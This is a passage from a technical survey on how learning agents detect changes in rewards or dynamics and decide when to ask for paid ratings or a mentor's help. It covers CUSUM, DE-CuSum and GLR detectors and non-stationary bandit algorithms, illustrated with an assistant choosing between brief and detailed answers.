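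Large samples cause another kind of false alarm, in which a test detects a real difference that is too small to matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a numerical input, such as question length, between the two windows. For every possible cut-off, it calculates the share of questions below that length in each window, and it takes the largest difference between the two shares. With n questions in each window and a 5% rate of false alarms, the test raises an alarm if this difference exceeds about 1.36·√(2/n), which is 6 percentage points for windows of 1,000 questions and 0.6 points for windows of 100,000. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every test of this kind was highly significant but none of the differences had any practical importance.

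The choice of reference window also affects what a monitor can detect. Solozobov compared all later loans with one fixed early period. When he also shifted the borrowers' features artificially, the index for the features rose by up to 1.84 and the index for the scores by up to 0.92. But he had combined the monitors into a single severity score, and ordinary changes over the years had already pushed that score to its maximum in the later windows, so an operator watching only the combined score would have seen a permanent alarm. A reference window that moves forward in time avoids this but makes slow shifts hard to notice, because each window differs little from the one before.

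*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) attributes the false alarms of label-free detectors to the difficulty of telling noise from a change in distribution. How much a false alarm hurts the assistant depends on how it responds. If it asks for 100 ratings at a query cost of 0.2 each, the total query cost is 20 per false alarm.

A detector can raise fewer false alarms by watching only the inputs for which a change could affect a decision. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes tracking how many inputs fall into the region where a classifier is uncertain. On six datasets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity, this method detected drift reliably and gave significantly fewer false alarms than detectors that watch all the features. The assistant could likewise count the questions for which its estimates of the two styles are nearly equal. A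 sudden increase in tax questions would then matter only if the assistant was unsure which style to use for them. The count still depends only on the questions and the old ratings, so it can't detect a change in the user's taste.

### A corridor that becomes a choice

Changed dynamics are easier to handle in one respect, because the agent's old ratings remain valid. But they may no longer be the ratings it needs.

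Krueger and colleagues built a small environment called the "long-Y", a corridor that forks only at its end, so ideally the agent queries only the two end states. Their method sets the number of queries for each state and action to

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c,

where E is the number of episodes left, c is the query cost, k is a constant for how eager the agent is to query, and VOI is the value of information, meaning the extra reward per episode that the agent could expect if it knew the reward of this action exactly. For a corridor state the VOI is zero, because the agent would walk the same way whatever it found out. In runs of 4,096 episodes, this method did better in the long-Y than methods that query every state equally often.

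Suppose the corridor has nine states, and the agent has learned that the upper end gives 1.0 and the lower end 0.6. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the experiments. The agent has stopped querying and always goes to the upper end. Then the environment changes so that a door opens in the fifth state, and an action that used to do nothing there now leads straight to the upper end, skipping states 6 to 9.

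The agent now has to choose between the door, which gives 1.0 from that point on, and the corridor, which gives 1.0 plus the rewards of states 6 to 9. It has never queried those four rewards. If each is 0.2, the corridor gives 1.8 and is the better choice, but if each is −0.2, the corridor gives 0.2 and the door is better. The agent's observations so far are the same in both cases, so it can't tell which to choose, even though its estimates for the two ends are still correct.

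Suppose the agent starts with the same beliefs as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where each unknown reward has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum of the four rewards then has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and knowing it would gain the agent about 0.8 per episode. With 1,000 episodes left and a query cost of 1, the agent can query each of the four states ten times, for a total cost of 40, and gain about 750. The door also changes the result of the formula. With k = 1, N jumps from zero to about 400 for each of the four states, then falls as the agent's estimates improve. Forty queries in total would be nearly enough, so N is too high at first. Krueger and colleagues also found that their value-based methods queried too much in another environment, and they suggest a smaller k.

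In this example, the agent learns about the door only if it tries the action that opens it. The agent can observe transitions without asking, but only those that follow from its own actions. It will notice in the next episode if a door closes on the path it uses, but it may never notice a shortcut that opens beside that path. This problem doesn't arise in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues because their agents know the dynamics from the start.

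The assistant from the first section faces a similar case when brief answers begin to make the user impatient. It can see the user's mood, so it notices within a few questions. If it already knows the mean reward of an answer to an impatient user, it can work out that detailed answers are now better and switch without asking for ratings. If it has never met an impatient user, that mean reward, x, is the only number it lacks. Brief answers then average (0.7 + x)/2, which is more than the 0.6 of detailed answers only if x is above 0.5, so a few ratings from the impatient user are enough to choose between them.

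In practice, an agent has to recognise changed dynamics from noisy data. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) tested an agent that learns a model of its environment from images and controls a simulated body. The agent had extra modules, called experts, for torsos three and five times as heavy as normal. When a test classed the dynamics as normal, the agent used its ordinary controller, and otherwise it switched to an expert. The table shows the results under four changes for which it had no expert.

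| Change | Cases classed as normal | Score with ordinary controller | Score with the option to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso twice as heavy | 29.8% | 40.1 | 35.9 |
| Gear at 0.3 | 45.7% | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| Friction at 0.2 | 98.9% | 934.9 | 926.9 |
| Damping doubled | 99.6% | 975.5 | 972.8 |

Under changed friction and damping, the ordinary controller still scored above 900, and the test almost always kept it running. Under the other two changes it scored very low, and the test classed most cases as abnormal, though only just over half with the weaker gear. Switching to the experts did not help, because they had learned to handle other changes. All the differences in score are smaller than the spread the paper reports for them. Noticing a change the agent has not trained for is useful mainly if the agent can then ask someone.

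### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that asks a mentor for help when its state is unlike earlier ones. The mentor is a person or policy that shows what to do in the current state. This is useful when mistakes can't be undone, because the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

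In this model, the payoff μ_t(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s avoids a catastrophe in round t, so the product of the payoffs over all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never sees payoffs, only the mentor's actions when it asks. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run minus its own.

Without further assumptions, the agent must keep asking in a fixed share of rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to be safe while the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the states into many small sections, with the safe action in each section independent of the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections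 then contain no query, and the agent has to guess in them. With the payoffs from their proof (and L = 1 in the notation below), a wrong guess causes a catastrophe with an average probability of about 0.000025. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is about 1 in 80,000.

Their positive result therefore relies on several assumptions:

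- **A fixed mentor.** The mentor's policy π^m is set before the run begins and never changes.
- **A learnable policy.** The agent knows a set of policies that contains the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn from examples. Formally, it must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if no small group of states can be too likely. Both numbers measure how many arbitrary patterns of actions the policies can produce.
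- **Local generalization.** An action that the mentor showed in a similar state is nearly as good as the one the mentor would show now. The difference in payoff is at most L·‖s − s′‖, the distance between the two states times a constant L.
- **A measure of distance.** The agent can find the exact distance to the nearest relevant state in which it asked for help.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to MDPs.

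1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in its set. It proposes an action by a weighted random choice among the policies.
2. It looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor showed that same action. If the distance is more than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor, takes the action the mentor shows, and stores the state with that action.
3. Otherwise it takes the action it proposed.
4. In every round, with a small fixed probability k/T, it also asks the mentor so as to update the weights. Each policy that disagrees with the mentor has its weight multiplied by 1/e, or about 0.37.

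The random queries in step 2 teach the agent to predict the mentor, which keeps the number of mistakes low. The distance rule in step 4 limits the damage of each mistake. If the agent takes its proposed action, the mentor showed that action in some state no more than ε away, so by local generalization the loss is at most Lε. If the agent makes R mistakes, the total loss is at most LεR. The distance rule doesn't cause too many queries, because only a limited number of states fit into a bounded space if each is more than ε from the others. Wrong proposals can trigger a few more queries, but at most about R.

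In an MDP, regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and follow their own paths. An agent that falls into a trap in the first round loses reward in every later one. Plaut and colleagues show that over T rounds, this regret is at most about T times the total loss in the catastrophe model. Since that loss shrinks towards zero as T grows, the regret grows more slowly than T. For states described by n numbers, regret and the number of queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, so the share of rounds with a query falls towards zero as T grows.

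The probability of a random query, T^(−1/(2n+2)), falls slowly with T if n is large. The table shows this probability, leaving out constants and the queries from the distance rule, whose number grows more slowly with T than the number of random queries.

| Numbers that describe a state (n) | Distance threshold ε in a million rounds | Share of rounds with a random query in a million rounds | Rounds needed for a share of 10% |
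|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 32% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 10^22 |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data would reduce the number of queries. They also list the need for a perfect measure of distance as a limitation, because reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem.

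### If the mentor changes their mind

The distance rule responds to input shift. When the assistant's user begins to ask about tax law, the new questions are far from all stored ones, so the assistant asks the mentor. If the mentor comes to prefer brief answers to the old questions, the distances stay the same, so the rule doesn't prompt the assistant to ask.

The guarantee also fails when the mentor changes their mind. Suppose the assistant gets exactly the same question as in round 10, when the mentor showed a detailed answer. The distance is 0, so local generalization implies that repeating the detailed answer loses nothing. This is true for a fixed mentor, who would show the same answer again. But a mentor who has changed their mind may now avoid that answer. The loss can then be as large as 1 at a distance of 0, so no choice of L makes the bound hold.

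The agent keeps making random queries, so it receives evidence of the change, but its weights adjust very slowly. For example, with n = 2 and a million questions, the assistant makes a random query on 10% of them. Suppose it has only two policies, always detailed and always brief, and the mentor prefers detailed answers up to question 300,000 and brief ones afterwards. Before the change, about 30,000 random queries count against the brief policy. It takes another 30,000 to cancel them, so the assistant keeps giving detailed answers until about question 600,000. If the mentor's preference changes after the halfway point, the assistant doesn't recover before the end of the run. For a change at a fixed fraction of the run, the number of wrong answers grows in proportion to T. A test for change on the same random queries would detect it much sooner, since almost every answer from the mentor would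 suddenly contradict the assistant's prediction.

An assistant that used only the distance rule would do worse. Once its stored questions covered everything the user asks, it would never ask for feedback again, making it a query-stopping agent despite its rule for asking.

The theorem allows payoffs to change from round to round, but with a fixed mentor, local generalization limits how much they can change, according to a footnote in the 2024 paper. The agent's regret also measures only how far it falls behind the mentor. If users come to want brief answers and the mentor keeps showing detailed ones, an agent that copies the mentor has no regret, even though its answers have become useless.

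### An experiment on when to hand over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested methods for deciding when to ask for help under input shift and changed dynamics. A "novice" agent learns to do well on a set of training tasks and is then tested on tasks with different starting states or transitions. At each step of the test, it can act itself or let an expert act, and it can take back control after the expert has helped. It never works with the expert during training, so it has to decide in advance when it will need help.

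Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty, set as a share α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 200 steps, the penalty is 0.05·α points per step. At α = 1, an agent that always lets the expert act scores about zero. Danesh and colleagues ran each method at six values of α between 0 and 1 and combined the results into one number, because a method that works well when the penalty is small may ask for help far too often when it is large.

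The designer also has to choose between methods before seeing the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulated the test using only the training tasks. They trained a weaker version of the novice on a few of these tasks to stand in for the novice, and used the fully trained novice as the expert. To set up this simulation, the designer needs to know roughly how badly the real novice will do on the new tasks, because the weaker version should do about as badly.

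Danesh and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 2,600 policies from 23 methods in 19 environments, such as grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. The methods included asking at random with a fixed probability, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and reinforcement learning. None was consistently best. To see how much better a method could be, the researchers also trained a policy directly on the test tasks with the expert present, which a real agent could not do. This policy performed far better than all the others. They attribute the gap to the simple kind of policy the methods use, because the researchers' way of choosing between candidates worked well.

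In this benchmark, the expert's policy and the rewards stay the same during the test, so the results don't show how any of these methods would handle an expert who changes their mind.

### When nobody is there to give the reward

So far, an agent that asked for feedback always received it. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a more general model, the monitored MDP, in which a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor has its own states and actions. For example, a state could be that the user has switched off rating prompts, and an action could be pressing a button to switch on a sensor. Paying c to see a reward is a special case in which the monitor always shows the reward when asked.

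As with paid queries, an optimistic agent can get stuck in this model. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, a corridor has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right end. The agent starts near the left end and sees what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which gives it a negative reward. If it assumes the best about both coins, it walks to the nearer one in every episode and never pushes the button. Parisi and colleagues' agent goes to the combination of state and action it has tried least whenever the logarithm of the time so far, divided by the number of tries, exceeds a threshold. Since the logarithm keeps growing, this agent never stops exploring for good. It tries each combination about twice as many times in its first million steps as in its first thousand. However, their proof of convergence assumes fixed rewards and transitions.

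If the human supervisor who gives the rewards leaves, the agent no longer sees them but still earns them. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* to separate the task from the feedback about it. When the agent can never see some rewards, they consider all the worlds that fit its observations, which differ only in those rewards. The agent should act as well as possible in the worst of these worlds. If one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent can never observe, it should take the gold, even though the third path might lead to a greater treasure.

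Their algorithm first makes the agent try to observe every reward, and assigns the lowest possible value to those the agent has never seen. It learned faster than the method of Parisi and colleagues in more than four dozen test environments.

The agent is pessimistic only about rewards it has never seen. Once it has seen a reward, it keeps using its estimate, however old. Suppose the assistant has learned from ratings that detailed answers have a mean reward of 0.8 and brief ones 0.2, and then the user switches off the rating prompts. The assistant can see that the prompts are off, but under the algorithm's rules it still treats 0.8 and 0.2 as the current means a year later.

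If rewards can drift, the worlds that fit the assistant's observations should also include those in which the means have moved since the last rating. This extension is not in the paper. If each mean can move by at most 0.001 per question, then after 300 questions without ratings, the mean for detailed answers could have fallen to 0.5 and the mean for brief ones risen to 0.5. The old ratings are enough to show that detailed answers are better until that point, after which the assistant needs a new rating to be sure.

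## Detecting a change from few paid observations

Because each new rating has a cost, the assistant should use as few as possible to find out whether the means have changed. A change detector is a statistical test that raises an alarm when recent ratings no longer fit the earlier ones. It can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or detect a real change late. The time between the change and the alarm is the detection delay. A more sensitive test has a shorter delay but raises more false alarms.

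### Adding up the evidence

Suppose detailed answers have had a mean reward of 0.8, and the assistant wants to know whether it has dropped to 0.4. A useless answer is three times as likely after such a drop as before it (0.6 against 0.2), and a useful answer is half as likely (0.4 against 0.8). The CUSUM procedure, short for cumulative sum, adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios. A useless answer adds 1.10 and a useful one subtracts 0.69, but the total never goes below zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, write it as

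W_n = max{0, W_{n−1} + ln( f₁(x_n) / f₀(x_n) )}, with W₀ = 0.

Here x_n is the n-th rating, and f₀ and f₁ are its probabilities before and after the change. The procedure raises an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold b. The table shows eleven ratings with b = 3, where the mean drops after the fifth rating.

| Rating | Answer useful? | Evidence | Total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | −0.69 | 0 |
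| 3 | no | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | yes | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| 5 | yes | −0.69 | 0 |
| 6 | no | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 7 | yes | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| 8 | no | +1.10 | 1.50 |
| 9 | no | +1.10 | 2.60 |
| 10 | yes | −0.69 | 1.91 |
| 11 | no | +1.10 | 3.01 |

The alarm comes at the sixth rating after the drop. With a threshold of 1, the useless answer at rating 3 would have caused a false alarm.

The floor at zero keeps the detection delay short. Before the drop, the evidence averages −0.33 per rating, so without the floor a thousand ratings would take the total to about −335. After the drop, the evidence averages +0.38 per rating, so the total would take almost 900 ratings to get back to zero.

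With a threshold of b, at least e^b ratings pass on average before a false alarm, which is 20 for a threshold of 3 and 1,000 for a threshold of 6.9. The average delay in detecting a change is roughly b/D, where D is the average evidence per rating after the change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions), here 0.38. A threshold of 6.9 gives a delay of about 18 ratings. Doubling the threshold doubles the delay to 36 ratings but multiplies the minimum average number of ratings before a false alarm by a thousand. Xie and colleagues cite a theorem that no test can do better than this in the limit of very rare false alarms.

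Small changes take much longer to detect. If the mean drops only from 0.8 to 0.7, D is 0.028, and a CUSUM test designed for that drop needs about 245 ratings at the same threshold.

### Looking only when a change is plausible

CUSUM needs a rating in every round. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) studies how many of these observations a detector can skip. One example is a sensor that monitors a seabird habitat for months and uses battery power for every reading.

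In this model, if the change has not yet happened, it happens in the next round with a fixed probability ρ, the prior rate. The detector should minimize the average delay while limiting both the probability of a false alarm and the average number of observations before the change. Observations after the change need no separate limit, because a short delay keeps them few.

Their rule tracks p, the probability that the change has already happened, and uses two thresholds, B and A, with B below A.

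1. In every round, p first rises to p + (1 − p)ρ, because the change may have happened in that round.
2. If p was at least B at the end of the previous round, the detector makes an observation. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ of what it saw.
3. If p is now above A, the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose the assistant uses this rule with ρ = 0.001, B = 0.05 and A = 0.99, again for a drop from 0.8 to 0.4. Starting from zero, p passes 0.05 after 52 rounds without a rating, so the assistant asks for its first rating in round 53. If the answer was useful, p falls to 0.027, and the assistant goes another 25 rounds without asking. If it was useless, p rises to 0.14, and the assistant asks again in the next round. Seven useless answers in a row raise p to 0.992 and trigger the alarm. Because an alarm requires p to be above A, the probability of a false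 alarm is at most 1 − A, or 1% here.

As in Dance and Silander's model, uncertainty grows while the assistant isn't asking for ratings, until asking for one is worthwhile. With ρ = 0, p would stay at zero and the assistant would never ask.

Banerjee and Veeravalli compared their two-threshold rule with the classical Shiryaev rule, which also tracks p but observes in every round. In simulations, observations came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean that rose from 0 to 1. The probability of a false alarm was 1 in 10,000, and ρ ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The two-threshold rule could skip up to a quarter of the observations before the change with almost no increase in delay, and up to 70% if the designer accepted a 10% longer delay.

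The delay grows much faster when the detector skips almost every observation. For a smaller rise, from 0 to 0.75, with ρ = 0.001 and a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 1,000, observing in 7.6% of the rounds before the change gave an average delay of 75 rounds, compared with about 34 under their approximation for the classical rule. With ρ = 0.01 and only 0.33% of rounds observed, the delay was 250 rounds instead of about 14. Saving that many observations requires a lower threshold of about 0.94, so the detector doesn't make its first observation until the prior alone has made a change 94% likely, which takes about 275 rounds.

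Skipping rounds at random saves observations less effectively than the two-threshold rule. In simulations where both methods used half of the observations before the change, the two-threshold rule had a clearly shorter delay, especially when changes were rare. A detector that skips at random still misses half the observations after the change, when they are most useful, whereas the two-threshold rule observes every round once it has some evidence of a change. For any fixed limit on observations before the change, the two-threshold rule's delay approaches that of the classical rule as the false-alarm limit goes to zero, because it then spends most of the delay gathering evidence above the lower threshold.

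The designer can also set the two thresholds almost separately, choosing the upper one from the false-alarm limit alone and the lower one from the observation limit. When Banerjee and Veeravalli held the upper threshold at 0.99 and moved the lower one from 0.10 to 0.70, the false-alarm probability stayed at 0.0064. The two-threshold rule isn't always exactly optimal. With ρ = 0.7, for example, the best policy had three thresholds. But in all the exceptions Banerjee and Veeravalli found, a change was very likely in every round and the detector made almost no observations before it.

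### The version without a prior

An assistant rarely knows how likely a change is in each round. For this case, *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) adapts CUSUM in a similar way. Its DE-CuSum procedure lets the total W fall below zero. While W is negative, the detector makes no observations and W rises by a fixed amount μ per round. The detector starts observing again when W reaches zero.

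The assistant therefore stays silent longer when the evidence against a change is stronger. With μ = 0.037, one useful rating takes W from 0 to −0.69, and the assistant stays silent for 19 rounds. After one useless rating followed by two useful ones, W is −0.29, and the silence lasts eight rounds.

The designer chooses μ to control how often the detector observes. Before a change, the share of rounds with an observation is about

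μ / (μ + D₀),

where D₀ is the average amount by which each rating lowers the total before the change. For the assistant, D₀ is 0.33, so μ = 0.037 gives a share of 10%. If μ were zero, W would never rise again after its first dip below zero, and the assistant would be a query-stopping agent.

For the same threshold, DE-CuSum never raises an alarm earlier than CUSUM on the same sequence of observations, so it has no more false alarms. Its average delay is longer by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the threshold. In simulations where the mean rose from 0 to 0.75, skipping half of the observations before the change added little delay, and skipping three quarters added about six rounds. To bound the delay under the worst possible history, the designer must also limit how far W can fall, because one extreme observation could otherwise cause a very long run of skipped observations. Yes-or-no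 ratings don't need this limit, since a single rating lowers W by at most 0.69.

If μ stays fixed, the number of queries still grows in proportion to the length of the run, but the designer can choose a smaller μ for a longer run. The following rough calculation, which is not a published result, illustrates the benefit. Suppose the mean of detailed answers may drop once from 0.8 to 0.4 while brief answers stay at 0.6, so the assistant loses 0.2 per question until it switches. Each rating costs 0.2, and the run has 100,000 questions. The ratings before the change cost about 60,000μ. The silent rounds delay the switch by about 1/μ questions, which loses another 0.2/μ. These two amounts are equal at μ = 0.0018 and add up to about 220, with about 550 ratings over the run. If the run is four times as long and μ is halved, the total only doubles.

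### When the assistant doesn't know the means

These methods require the distribution of rewards both before and after the change. The assistant can estimate the first from its old ratings, but it usually can't know the second. If it uses CUSUM to detect a drop from 0.8 to 0.4, and the mean actually drops to 0.7, the evidence averages −0.16 per rating. The total keeps returning to zero, and an alarm comes only by chance. The average evidence is positive only if the new mean is below 0.61. This does no harm if brief answers have a mean of 0.6, because detailed answers are still better after any drop that leaves their mean above 0.61. If brief answers had a mean of 0.75, the same detector would miss drops that make brief answers better, such as the drop to 0.7.

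The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test removes this assumption. Besson and colleagues use a version for rewards between 0 and 1. After n ratings, it considers every way to split them into an earlier part with s ratings and average a, and a later part with n − s ratings and average b. If m is the average of all n ratings, the evidence for a change at that point is

s · kl(a, m) + (n − s) · kl(b, m),

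where kl(x, y) = x·ln(x/y) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). The test raises an alarm if the evidence for any split exceeds a threshold. Besson and colleagues prove that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ for a somewhat complicated threshold. For practical use they recommend the simpler ln(n^(3/2)/δ).

Suppose δ = 0.05, and exactly 80% of the earlier answers and 40% of the later ones were useful. If both parts have the same number of ratings, the test needs about 60 in each to detect the change. With 1,000 earlier ratings, it needs about 37 later ones. A short history makes a change harder to detect because the test has to estimate the old mean as well as the new one.

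CUSUM, the two-threshold rule and the GLR test also assume a single stream of observations that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. A sensor can take a reading at any time using a little battery power, but the assistant can get a rating for a brief answer only by giving one, even if it expects that answer to be worse.

### Arms the agent hardly plays

The simplest way to use a detector in a bandit is to run a standard algorithm for fixed rewards, feed each arm's rewards into a detector, and restart the algorithm after an alarm. This fails when a rarely played arm improves, because the detector gets almost no data on that arm.

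Suppose detailed answers have a mean rating of 0.6 and brief ones 0.4, and every answer comes with a free rating. The assistant uses klUCB, a relative of UCB-1 that calculates each arm's highest plausible mean with the kl function. By question 20,000 it has given about 120 brief answers and gives another one about every 1,600 questions on average. If the mean of brief answers now rises to 0.8, a GLR test needs about 40 new ratings of them, which would take 64,000 questions to collect at that pace. The actual wait would be shorter, because a "useful" rating raises the highest plausible mean of brief answers, and klUCB then gives another one almost at once. But the first brief answer after the rise may still be thousands of questions away, and a "useless" rating can cause another long wait.

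Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* that a detector needs on the order of log T observations after a change, but an algorithm for fixed rewards plays an inferior arm only about log T times in a whole run of T steps. The delay in detecting a change in that arm, and the resulting regret, can therefore be proportional to T.

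The solution is forced exploration, which means playing every arm at a set rate, including those that look inferior. In Besson and colleagues' GLR-klUCB, each of the A arms gets one forced play every A/α rounds, where

α = α₀ · √(k · A · ln T / T).

Here k is one plus the number of alarms so far, and α₀ is a constant. For two styles, 100,000 questions and α₀ = 1, the assistant gives one forced answer in each style about every 130 questions, and about every 93 questions after the first alarm. Over a run without changes, the forced brief answers lose about 150 in reward. If brief answers improve to 0.8 at question 20,000, forced answers alone provide the 40 ratings within about 5,200 questions, at a loss of about 1,050, compared with 16,000 if the assistant never detected the change. klUCB also learns from the forced answers, so it may start choosing brief ones before the alarm and reduce this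 loss.

M-UCB, an earlier method, uses the same regular schedule for forced exploration but a simpler detector. It raises an alarm if the averages of the first and second halves of an arm's w most recent rewards differ by more than a threshold. CUSUM-UCB explores at random times, estimates each arm's mean from the first M rewards, then runs a CUSUM-style test for a shift of at least ε. To set the parameters of either method, the designer has to know the size of the smallest change. Besson and colleagues also found mistakes in the published proof for CUSUM-UCB, which applies a standard inequality to a random number of observations.

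### How often to force a look

The right rate of forced exploration balances two losses. Forced plays lose on the order of αT over the run. Each change goes unnoticed for about log T forced plays of the changed arm, which are A/α rounds apart. With N breakpoints, delays therefore lose on the order of N·A·log T/α. The two losses are equal when α = √(A·N·log T/T), and both are then of order

√(A · N · T · log T).

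Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a worst-case regret below order √(A·N·T), so this bound is within a factor of √(log T) of the best possible. The calculation needs N, which the agent usually doesn't know. GLR-klUCB replaces N with k, so it explores more after every alarm. Early delays are longer than with the ideal rate, but their sum is still of the right order.

*Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) also does not need to know N, but it makes forced exploration depend on the time since the last alarm. With two arms and the paper's exploration constant set to 1, forced rounds start 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on questions after the last alarm. After 100 questions they are about 20 questions apart, and after 20,000 about 280. The number of forced plays since the last alarm grows as the square root of the time. Over a run with M stretches between changes, the total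 number of forced plays is at most of order √(MT), whatever M is. The drawback is a longer delay in detecting a change that follows a long quiet period. In the example with 40 ratings, the delay would be at least twice as long as with one forced answer every 130 questions. In the paper's simulations, this schedule generally had lower regret than exploration at a constant rate.

| Method | Regret with N breakpoints | What the designer must know |
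|---|---|---|
| M-UCB and CUSUM-UCB | √(N·A·T·log T) | T, N and the size of the smallest change |
| GLR-klUCB | √(N·A·T·log T) / (smallest change)² | T |
| Modular method of Huang and colleagues | √(N·A·T·log T) | T and a bound on the noise |
| M-UCB or GLR with diminishing exploration | √(N·A·T), up to logarithms | not N |

The bounds in the first row also get worse as the smallest change gets smaller. The table leaves out this dependence where the sources treat the size of the change as a constant.

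Huang and colleagues' analysis applies to any standard bandit algorithm combined with any detector, if each meets a general condition. The bandit algorithm must have regret of order √T when rewards are fixed, up to logarithmic factors. The detector must need only on the order of log T observations before and after a change. The bandit algorithm is not given the rewards from forced plays, so its known regret bound still applies between alarms. The total regret is then at most the sum of five parts, from false alarms, late alarms, ordinary learning between changes, detection delays and forced exploration.

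The guarantees for both GLR-klUCB and the modular method hold only if changes are far enough apart. If an alarm comes late, the detector may have too few rewards from the new period to notice the next change, and one missed change could lead to another. Huang and colleagues require a gap of order √(T·log T) between changes. The constants also matter. For the example above, with a change of 0.4 and α₀ = 1, Besson and colleagues' condition requires about 140,000 questions between changes, which is longer than the whole run.

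The methods seem to work outside these conditions. Besson and colleagues report good performance for GLR-klUCB on more realistic problems. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, detectors that missed one change tended to catch later ones. Other tests may trigger too rarely to be useful. MASTER, like HyQue, runs learners on several time scales. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis finding that MASTER's detection test cannot trigger in runs shorter than 143 billion rounds.

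### When each look has a price

All of these bandit methods receive a reward in every round, so the detector can monitor the arm the agent plays most without requesting extra feedback. If the average rating of detailed answers drops from 0.8 to 0.4 after 1,000 ratings, a GLR test raises an alarm after about 37 more questions. If the assistant asks for ratings only on its forced answers, once every 130 questions per style, collecting those 37 ratings takes about 4,800 questions.

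When the assistant has to limit how many ratings it asks for, their timing matters more. With forced exploration on a fixed schedule, the assistant waits another 130 questions after a surprising rating before it checks again, while a rule like DE-CuSum checks at once. This calculation is an illustration with known means, not a published result. Suppose the mean rating of brief answers may rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the assistant asks for a rating on one brief answer per 130 questions on average before the change. With a threshold of 9.2, a CUSUM test needs about 27 ratings after the change, which take about 3,600 questions on the fixed schedule. With DE-CuSum, the assistant asks for ratings at the same average rate before the change but asks for most of the later ones in a row, so it raises the alarm about 400 questions after the change.

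Besson and colleagues describe AdSwitch, an algorithm for unknown N that uses a similar idea without needing to know the arms' means. From time to time, it picks a possible change size Δ at random and plays a ruled-out arm about 1/Δ² times in a row, which is enough to reveal a change of that size. Its detector is very slow, with computing time that grows as T⁴, and GLR-klUCB had much lower regret in Besson and colleagues' experiments.

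Query costs also increase the regret from learning again after an alarm. In the modular analysis, the part for ordinary learning assumes free rewards, so it grows as √T. With a query cost c, the worst-case regret of learning in a stretch of n rounds is of order (cA)^(1/3)·n^(2/3), as in the method of Tucker and colleagues. Over N + 1 stretches of equal length, this adds up to

(c · A · (N + 1))^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

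Watching for changes adds only about √((c + g)·A·N·T·log T) to the total loss, where g is the reward lost on each forced play of an inferior arm. This estimate roughly extends the modular bound, which Huang and colleagues prove only for free rewards. With two styles, one change, c = g = 0.2 and 100,000 questions, the relearning part is about 2,000 and the watching part about 960, ignoring constants. If the run is 64 times as long, the relearning part grows 16-fold and the watching part only about 9- to 10-fold.

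## Asking again after an alarm or on a schedule

After an alarm, the assistant has reason to think its old ratings no longer describe its answers. It then has to decide how many new ratings to ask for, which style to ask about, and which old ratings to keep.

### How many new ratings

The best number of ratings depends on how many questions remain. Suppose the assistant discards all its ratings and must choose between two styles with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, without knowing which is which. As in the example with the swap at question 20,000, each rating subtracts 1 from its total reward. The assistant asks for the same number of ratings on each style, then commits to one. If it chooses the wrong style, it loses an average of 0.2 on every remaining question.

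| Questions left | Best number of ratings | Expected loss, including ratings | Ratings under Fixed-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 180 | 250 | 1,170 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 150 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 57 | 63 |

Fixed-N requests more feedback because it allows for gaps much smaller than 0.2. An assistant that doesn't know the gap can avoid most of the extra requests by stopping as soon as one style is clearly ahead.

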